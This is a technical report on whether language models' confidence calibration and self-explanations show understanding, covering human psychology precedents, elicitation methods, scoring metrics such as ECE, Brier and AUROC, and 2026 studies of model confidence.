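# Confidence calibration and self-explanation as tests of whether a language model understands

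## What is being inferred from confidence and explanation

Evaluators use confidence calibration and self-explanation to judge whether a large language model understands what it is doing. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A self-explanation is the model's own account of a rule it is using or of why it gave an answer. Teachers look for similar signs of understanding in pupils, but a model can do well on both measures and still lack the understanding they seem to indicate.

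In an invented example, an evaluator asks a model for the leap-year rule, and the model gives it correctly: a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The evaluator then asks about 100 different years, and the model reports 95% confidence in every answer. Ninety-five of them are ordinary years such as 2023 and 2024, and the model gets them all right. The other five are 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100 and 2200, which the model wrongly calls leap years. For all 100 years, it checked only whether the year was divisible by 4.

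The model is perfectly calibrated on this test, since its stated confidence and its accuracy are both 95%. Its statement of the rule is also correct. Yet its answers are wrong whenever the rule and the shortcut disagree. If the evaluator had picked only years between 1901 and 2099, the shortcut would have made no mistakes, because the only century year in that range, 2000, is divisible by 400.

Three claims are easy to confuse here: that the model knows this answer, say that 2024 is a leap year; that it grasps the rule behind the answer, and so would get 2100 right too; and that it knows how it reached the answer. The invented model knows most of the answers, does not use the rule, and misdescribes how it reaches them. If it had said instead, "I only checked whether the year divides by 4," it would know how it reached its answers but still lack the rule. A model that handled every century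 year correctly but could not say how would have the rule without knowing how it reached its answers.

### What counts as understanding

In this report, understanding has a functional sense. It means the ability to apply a rule or concept correctly in different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. For the leap-year rule, these tasks include deciding whether a given year is a leap year, counting the leap days between two dates, finding the error in someone else's calendar program, and naming a year for which the simple version of the rule fails.

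Many people will object that understanding is more than performance, since a big enough lookup table would pass any fixed test on leap years and few would say it understands anything. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar point about self-monitoring. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity inside a model crossed a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably without monitoring the model's state as such, and its output would look the same as that of a system that did.

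The functional definition does not answer this objection, but it does make a claim that a test can refute. A model that calls 2100 a leap year fails by the functional definition and probably by any richer one. If a model handles unfamiliar uses, it has the ability, though whether it has anything more remains open. Requiring unfamiliar uses also weakens the lookup-table example a little, because a table covers only the uses someone thought to include.

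### Where the signals come from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. If a question's options are labelled A and B, an evaluator can measure the model's log-probability confidence from the probability it assigns to each label. The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This is verbal confidence, and it may differ from the log-probability measure. Abstention, or declining to answer, is a coarser signal. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, gives the example of a clinical system that may need to say "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing, so that the case goes to a clinician.

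The model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those numbers, such as whether the answer the model is about to give is likely to be right.

A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so it can influence the answer, whereas a post-hoc explanation is written afterwards and cannot have influenced it.

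A model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs lacks. Without privileged access, an accurate self-report might just be a good guess based on the question. Researchers disagree about how much of it models have.

### The premises

Drawing a conclusion about understanding from calibration or a good explanation requires several further premises. The table lists each premise, the kind of test that bears on it, and the result for the leap-year model.

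| Premise | What tests it | The leap-year model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence varies with whether the answer is right | Scores for calibration and for discrimination (how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones) | Calibrated, but a flat 95% ranks nothing |
| It varies because of the model's own hold on the question, and not because of surface cues or general difficulty | Changing the cues while the right answer stays the same; comparing the model's confidence with other models' errors | Does not arise, since confidence never varies |
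| The match survives further training, longer reasoning and different scoring rules | Measuring again under each condition | Unknown |
| A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones can use the rule elsewhere | Tasks that call for the rule in unfamiliar ways | Not supported |
| The explanation states the rule correctly | Marking it against the rule | Holds |
| A model that can state a rule can use it | The same tasks of use | Fails on five century years |
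| The explanation describes what determined the answer | Predicting later answers from the explanation; comparing it with internal activity | Fails: the stated rule predicts "no" for 2100 |

Even good calibration is evidence of understanding only if we assume that calibration is tied to how a model uses a concept. Inferring understanding from explanation requires a corresponding assumption, which school exams also rely on. Exams use a few well-chosen questions (keystones) to test a whole concept because only a person who had grasped it would answer them correctly. It doesn't follow that the same questions work for a model.

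The last premise in the table, faithfulness, supports a different claim: that the model knows how it reached its answer. A model could be wrong about this and still use the rule correctly.

### The human precedent

With people, these premises hold often enough that nobody has to state them. Someone who can recite the leap-year rule has usually practised it, including on century years, and so can apply it too. Someone who is sure has usually had some experience of being right. But psychologists have found that explanation and confidence are both less reliable signals than everyday life suggests.

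*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic work on how people report their own reasons. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, in fact identical, was the best. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it mattered, usually with a worried look.

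Other studies followed the same pattern. In one, psychologists had 81 students memorise word pairs, some of them chosen to prompt particular answers later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the prompting doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all of the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

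Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. His subjects had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. The subjects who had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, all credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

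Nisbett and Wilson's most important finding for language models came from describing several experiments to people who had not taken part in them. These observers predicted much the same influences that the subjects had reported, including the mistaken ones, so the subjects' reports showed no sign of drawing on anything private. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer "why did you do that?" from shared theories about what usually causes what. People cite a stocking's knit or weave as a reason for liking it, rather than its place on the table, because knit and weave sound like plausible reasons. On this account, a report can easily be correct when the real cause is also the plausible one, but an outsider would then have guessed it too. An accurate self-explanation is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge until someone has checked whether an outsider could have guessed the same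 thing.

The paper acknowledges several limits. The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about which influences would matter were no better than their subjects' reports. The hidden influence may often have been one of several causes, so a subject who named a different cause may have named a more important one. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position just to avoid looking silly. The questions came seconds or minutes after the choice, so the studies leave open whether people would do better if an experimenter coached them or interrupted them in mid-thought. The findings rule out taking such reports on trust, but they do not show that accurate reports are impossible.

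These experiments concern knowledge of how one reached an answer. The standard source on confidence in one's grasp of a mechanism is a 2002 paper by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

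The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.49), according to a later calculation from two of the original studies. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Education does not eliminate this overconfidence. Gaviria and Corredor cite work in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not their ability to explain everyday devices.

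One proposed cause is that people confuse two questions. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* distinguishes knowing how to operate a device, which psychologists call "functional understanding", from knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. For example, a person can pair a phone with a speaker without knowing anything about short-range radio. This use of "functional" is narrower than the sense defined above. The philosophical essay *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding (2009)* concludes more broadly that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding.

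The illusion seems to count against confidence and in favour of explanation, since people's ratings fell when they tried to explain. The usual account is that explaining exposes particular gaps in what people know, but at least part of the drop looks like a general loss of confidence. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports a first experiment in which 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the other five. Two further experiments, with a comparison group that explained nothing, again found that explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of unrelated things. For example, failing to explain a zipper left people less sure about how snow forms.

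Self-explanation may also be a weaker test of understanding for a language model than for a person. Explaining exposes a person's ignorance largely because the person gets stuck. A model's training makes it good at continuing fluently, so it may not get stuck as visibly.

### How the hope arose that models know what they know

Research at the AI company Anthropic raised hopes that language models could do better. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first tested models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on multiple-choice questions. When the models only had to pick a lettered option, the largest models' answer probabilities matched their success rates well. This calibration generally improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy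 and calibration, and even 20 examples in the prompt did not help.

They then had the model answer open-ended questions and asked it whether each answer was true. The probability it put on "True", which they called P(True), helped separate right answers from wrong ones, more so when the model first saw five of its own attempts. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%.

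The researchers also had the model attempt each trivia question 30 times, recorded how often it was right, and trained it to predict that share from the question alone, with no proposed answer. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The usual score for such a signal is AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher value than one it cannot, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With training on trivia only, P(IK) scored 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.928 on arithmetic and only 0.606 on a story-completion task. Calibration on the unfamiliar tasks was often poor, mostly because the model was underconfident. Still, some of the behaviour looked a lot like self-knowledge. For a question about an obscure rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

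P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size but different training data, on trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only model B could answer. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it could answer and 0.409 on those only A could answer. P(IK) therefore contained a small signal specific to each model.

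The researcher Owain Evans gave an example in which the task is to name a composite number (one with divisors besides 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picks whole numbers at random from that range will be right about three times in four. It could report 75% confidence and be almost perfectly calibrated without understanding what a composite number is.

The paper claimed less than its title might suggest. It listed calibration, self-knowledge and explainability as separate parts of honesty, and did not study whether models reveal their reasoning faithfully. Its experiments dealt almost entirely with models that had received only their initial training on text, and it warned that models trained further for a purpose, as chatbots are, would be less well calibrated.

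Four years later, Liu and colleagues still find the literature split. Some studies report behaviour that resembles self-monitoring, and others conclude that models are far from making effective judgments of confidence. The studies may disagree partly because some measure calibration and others measure discrimination, and a model can have one without the other. For example, the leap-year model is perfectly calibrated, but because it always gives 95% confidence, its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

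## Eliciting and scoring a model's confidence

A model can have calibration without discrimination, so an evaluator has to measure the two separately. The evaluator first gets a confidence figure from the model for each question, then turns the figures into a score. Choices at either step can change the result.

### Before or after the answer

The evaluator can ask the model for its confidence before it attempts a question or after it has answered. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives typical prompts for both. In the first, the model sees only the question and is told to estimate its chance of success, from 0 to 100%, without solving it. In the second, the model sees the question and its own answer, and is asked how likely that answer is to be correct.

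A model's confidence before answering estimates a different probability from its confidence afterwards. In the notation of *CALIBER* (2026), the first estimates $P(c=1 \mid x)$ and the second estimates $P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$, where $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the model's reasoning, $\hat{y}$ is its answer, and $c=1$ means the answer is correct. If the model makes a mistake halfway through a calculation, only the later estimate can take the mistake into account.

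Asking a model for its confidence after it answers usually works better than asking before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on 1,800 questions in each subject area. In nearly every setting, the confidence given afterwards was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gains were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics, perhaps because working through a problem reveals difficulties that the question alone does not.

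Sometimes the evaluator has to ask for a model's confidence before it answers, for example to decide which questions to send to a stronger model without first paying for an answer. When asked afterwards, a model may favour an answer because it is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests for this by presenting an answer either as the model's earlier reply or as something the user supplied.

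### Where the number comes from

Answer probabilities are the most direct source. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator divides the probability of each option's label by the total, so that the options add up to 1. A free-form answer contains many tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would penalise long answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, therefore averages the log-probability over the answer's $L$ tokens:

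$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The probability a model assigns to the words of its answer gives a finely graded signal, but it partly measures fluency, so a correct answer in unusual words can get a low value. P(True), the method from Kadavath's team, avoids some of this problem because it measures the probability the model assigns to the answer being true, rather than to its wording.

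The probabilities are often unavailable. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) could not get any from OpenAI's o3 or usable ones from DeepSeek's models, and GPT-4o returned them for only the five most likely tokens. They also found that a chain of thought distorts these probabilities, because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however doubtful the reasoning was.

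Measuring agreement across samples requires only the model's text. The evaluator asks the same question several times and takes the share of answers that match the most common one, so 7 matching answers out of 10 give a confidence of 0.7. The model must generate several full answers per question, and if the answers are free-form, someone (usually another model) must decide which ones mean the same thing. Agreement measures only how consistent the answers are. A mistaken rule can produce consistent answers as easily as a correct one, so the leap-year model would call 2100 a leap year every time.

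Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is easy and works with any chatbot, so ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ConfidenceBench* to compare 15 commercial models. Its main weakness is that the numbers are coarse. On one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the numbers stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. The stated number may also reflect the wording of the prompt or, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues, the model's commitment to its answer.

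Hedging words are closer to how people normally express doubt, but the evaluator has to convert them into numbers. One way is to give the model a fixed list of phrases, each with a probability range. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) through "Better than even" (50 to 60%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Hedges that a model chooses for itself, such as "it is likely that", are harder to score. Liu and colleagues also cite several studies in which leading models' hedges largely failed to match their internal uncertainty.

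An evaluator with access to the model's hidden states can also use a probe. Training one requires a set of questions with marked answers, but running it afterwards takes almost no compute.

### Four scores

Suppose there are $n$ questions. Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence on question $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy among answers given with similar confidence. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and takes the gap between average confidence $\bar{p}_b$ and accuracy $\bar{y}_b$ in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

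$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b-\bar{y}_b\right|$$

ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Evaluators check this by subtracting overall accuracy from average confidence.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

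The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Lower scores are better. If an answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score for stating $p$ is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p=q$. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence will average 0.1875.

The Brier score splits into three parts. If $n_k$ answers share the confidence $p_k$ and have accuracy $\bar{y}_k$, and overall accuracy is $\bar{y}$, then

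$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

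AUROC measures discrimination. With $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones, the formula is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{(\text{pairs where the right answer has higher confidence})+\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{ties})}{n_1 n_0}$$

Only the order of the confidence figures matters, so halving all of them would leave AUROC unchanged.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Model A's stated confidence is always 70%. Model B's is 95% when its answer is right and 85% when it is wrong.

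| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 0.22 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2185 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.2185 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model B's ECE comes from two bins. Its confidence is 5 points too low on the 700 right answers and 85 points too high on the 300 wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.85², or about 0.22. Model A's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

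Model A has a better ECE and a slightly better Brier score, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. With model B, a user who accepts only answers with confidence above 90% gets all 700 right answers and none of the wrong ones. Neither calibration nor the Brier score alone shows whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score's resolution term does show this, but evaluators often report only the total score.

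Model B's fault is also much easier to fix. An evaluator with some marked answers can learn to read 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong". This doesn't work for model A, because it gives the same number to right and wrong answers.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Model B's ECE is 0.29 with ten bins of equal width. With five, the 85% and 95% answers fall into the same bin, where average confidence is 92% and accuracy is 70%, and ECE drops to 0.22. Among published studies, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten equal bins, while Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence.

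A high AUROC is not enough either. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The AUROC is perfect because every right answer ranks above every wrong one, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled.

### Allowing for how good the model is at the task

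AUROC also tends to rise with a model's skill at the task, since a model that better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones has more information to base its confidence on. Psychologists address this with meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory.

The method starts with a two-way choice, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The model's skill is

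$$d' = z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's pattern of confidence ratings. Researchers usually find it by fitting a statistical model and then report the ratio

$$M_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

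A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. A ratio of 0.7 means they use only some of it, and a ratio above 1 means they also use other information.

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three such choices: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model judged 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models' confidence ratings were useful but fell short of the ideal. AUROC closely followed d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9). In one comparison, Mistral judging speech against writing had a lower AUROC than DeepSeek judging sentiment but a higher ratio, meaning that it made better use of the information it had.

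Meta-d′ works properly only for two-way choices. A model answering "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" isn't choosing between two fixed responses, so there is no d′ to compare with. Cacioli points out that if researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options anyway, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of data and their ratio is close to 1 by construction. For open questions, that paper instead uses the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

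$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty (entropy) about whether an answer is right, and $I$ is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces that uncertainty. Model A would score 0 and model B would score 1. Four real models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia, and the most accurate of them had the least informative confidence.

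All of these scores depend on accurate marking. An earlier version of the same paper ranked the models differently because its automatic marker missed right answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral dropped from first place to third.

Refusals pose a similar problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. Michael and colleagues dropped unusable replies, including 54 in which a model wrote something like "maybe", and kept only the questions that every model had answered. This cut their set of law-school logic questions from 230 to 86.

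### One response or the whole query

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two kinds of calibration. Response calibration compares the model's confidence with whether one particular answer is right, while capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which they estimate by sampling 100 answers.

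Suppose a model gets a question right on 60 attempts out of 100. The ideal confidence in any one finished answer is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The ideal confidence in the model's ability to answer the question is 0.6. If $s_i$ is the confidence on query $i$, $\mu_i$ the expected accuracy and $N$ the number of queries, the two kinds of Brier score are related as follows:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-\mu_i)^2}_{\text{capability}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left(\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{response}}\right)}_{\text{response}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i(1-\mu_i)}_{\text{luck of the draw}}$$

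In the example, a confidence of 0.6 has an expected response score of 0.24. All of this score comes from random variation between attempts, so the capability score is 0.

The difference between one answer's correctness and a model's expected accuracy matters when predicting how often the model will succeed over several tries. Yang and colleagues compared two predictors on 500 mathematics problems. One used the known correctness of a single sampled answer, and the other was a probe trained to estimate expected accuracy. For the model Qwen3-8B with 64 tries per problem, the mean squared error was 0.154 for the first predictor and 0.013 for the probe.

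Models also stated their chance of success before answering, and the quality of these estimates varied widely. On the mathematics problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a capability score of 0.019, far better than the 0.306 expected from random numbers. Qwen3-8B scored 0.467 on a set of hard factual questions, worse than random numbers (0.311).

Capability calibration matches understanding more closely because understanding is an ability. A model might answer a question about the year 2100 correctly once by luck, but not 95 times out of 100. However, expected accuracy on one question is weak evidence of whether the model can use the rule in other tasks.

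### Changing the words but not the meaning

A model's confidence should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should change when the answer does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turned this idea into three measures:

- Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence in the same answer across prompts that mean the same, averaged over questions.
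- Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation across answers that mean the same, such as "ovary" and "the ovary", again averaged over questions.
- Sensitivity compares the model's most common answer with its least common one. It measures how much further apart their confidence figures are than the figures for different wordings of the most common answer.

A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why ordinary scores can miss these faults. They generated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and gave one artificial estimator access to the difficulty of each question but not to the answers. Its ECE of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 would look excellent, but its sensitivity was 0 because it gave every answer to a question the same confidence.

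The researchers then tested five ways of estimating confidence on nine language models, using 4,000 questions from four sets. Stated confidence was the least robust. For one answer about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95% depending on how they asked. P(True) had the best AUROC, but it also varied a lot with the prompt.

Stated confidence was stable across equivalent answers, but largely because it barely changed whatever the answer. Asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, Mistral's model gave answers that included drama, rap, rock and reggae, and stated between 85% and 95% confidence in each. Only P(True) and raw answer probabilities were more sensitive than random numbers.

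These measures need no answer key, which makes them easier to apply, but they cannot show whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. An estimator that assigned higher confidence to wrong answers could still score high on sensitivity. The tests covered only factual questions in English, and another model (GPT-4o) judged which answers had the same meaning. They do show that a calibration result from one prompt may not hold for another prompt with the same meaning.

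### Hard tests and easy tests

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%, but the gap depended heavily on the question set. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 81% stated confidence and 42% accuracy on the law-school logic questions, while OpenAI's o3 had 76% stated confidence and 98% accuracy on school reading questions. Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and people show it too.

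Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the team built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty alone. The model learns a person's sex and that the person has reached a certain age, say 25. It guesses the age at which the person will die and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability. If the guess is $k$ and the permitted error is $r$, that probability is

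$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person reaches age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their accuracy was only 9.6%. Within 20 years, confidence averaged 80.5% and accuracy was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the wider margin, but by less than accuracy did. The five reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering, adjusted their confidence much better than the six chat models. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 3's confidence stayed at about 80% however hard the question was.

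Some of the models had probably memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers removed every answer with any sign of memorisation. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also found the effect, as all 12 models it compared were more overconfident on hard tasks than on standard ones.

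The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Harder questions lower accuracy much more than confidence, which produces overconfidence, while easier questions raise accuracy more than confidence, which produces underconfidence. A finding that a model is "overconfident by 9 points" therefore depends partly on how hard the test is. An evaluator could make the same model look overconfident or underconfident by changing the mix of questions.

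Newer models can be underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on all four types of question in tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that Gemini was the more accurate of the two but not the better calibrated, though Brier scores that are equal to three decimal places are weak support for that. A clearer result is that 5 of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting confidence honestly.

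### When stated confidence hits the ceiling

Small models often say they are nearly certain about almost everything. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to each of seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers, but they got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never stated a confidence below 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Recalibration helps little here because it cannot distinguish between answers given the same confidence.

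Replacing the number with the ten-phrase scale described above led five of the seven models to mostly stop answering the questions, and their accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 4.2%. The prompt may have caused this, since it asked about "the answer above" when the model had not yet given one. In the other study that used these ten phrases, the model saw its earlier answer before it was asked about it.

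Cacioli tested only trivia, with very short prompts and no randomness in the models' answers, and notes that other researchers have found more varied confidence in a model with 27 billion parameters. Cacioli recommends checking the raw confidence figures before computing any calibration score. The paper's check rejects a set of figures if it has fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of them are on the same side of 50%. Model A, which always reports 70% confidence, would fail both tests.

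A model can state nearly the same confidence for every answer and still contain information about which answers are right. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, studied Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that stated near-certainty 97.7% of the time. Its stated confidence predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. The spread of its probabilities for the first token of the answer reached 0.701, and probes of its hidden states reached 0.837 at best. The paper also reports 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but that method counts how many of the samples are correct, so it needs the answer key and doesn't show how well agreement alone would do.

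## Finding out what a confidence signal tracks

A high AUROC doesn't show why a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model also tends to give right answers more consistently, stick to them more readily, and get more of them on easy questions. Confidence that tracked any one of these differences would also produce a high AUROC.

Researchers can test what a confidence signal tracks by finding questions on which the candidates, such as consistency and accuracy, differ. If a model is consistent but wrong, for example, its confidence can match its consistency or its accuracy, but not both. Researchers took this approach in several 2026 studies and got different results for verbal confidence, trained probes and answer probabilities.

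### Correctness or commitment

Verbal confidence might reflect how likely a model is to stick with its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, tests this with a design adapted from experiments on rodents. In those experiments, an animal judges which odour dominates a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. Its willingness to wait shows how much it trusts its choice.

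The version for language models has two phases. In the first, the model answers a question and then, in a separate exchange, rates how likely its answer is to be correct. It uses either the ten-phrase scale described earlier or a number from 0 to 100. It is not told that another decision is coming. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again, but not its rating. It must either show the answer to a fictitious user or abstain, in which case the user gets "I don't know". Kumaran also recorded the model's log-probability confidence when it first chose its answer.

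Each confidence signal can then predict two things about the same answers: whether they are right, and whether the model will withhold them. The decision-truth gap is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta_{DT}=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term is the chance that an answer the model later shows had higher confidence than one it later withholds. The second is the usual measure, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. A positive gap means that confidence is a better predictor of whether the model shows an answer than of whether the answer is right.

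Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 each answered two sets of questions without reasoning first. One set had factual questions with four options, and the other had harder science questions with ten. This gives eight combinations of model and question set.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention | Decision-truth gap | Median gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal confidence, ten phrases | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.82 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
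| Verbal confidence, number | 0.50 to 0.68 | 0.46 to 0.88 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Log-probability confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.84 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on the science questions, where it answered "100" more than 98% of the time.

The contrast is clearest for Qwen 3 on the factual questions. Its stated confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.88 but correctness with only 0.63. Its log-probability confidence predicted correctness (0.73) slightly better than abstention (0.67). Qwen withheld only about 45 of 500 answers in this test, so its abstention figures are fairly uncertain. Log-probability confidence also had gaps between the two AUROCs on the factual questions for Gemma 3 (0.14) and GPT-4o (0.10).

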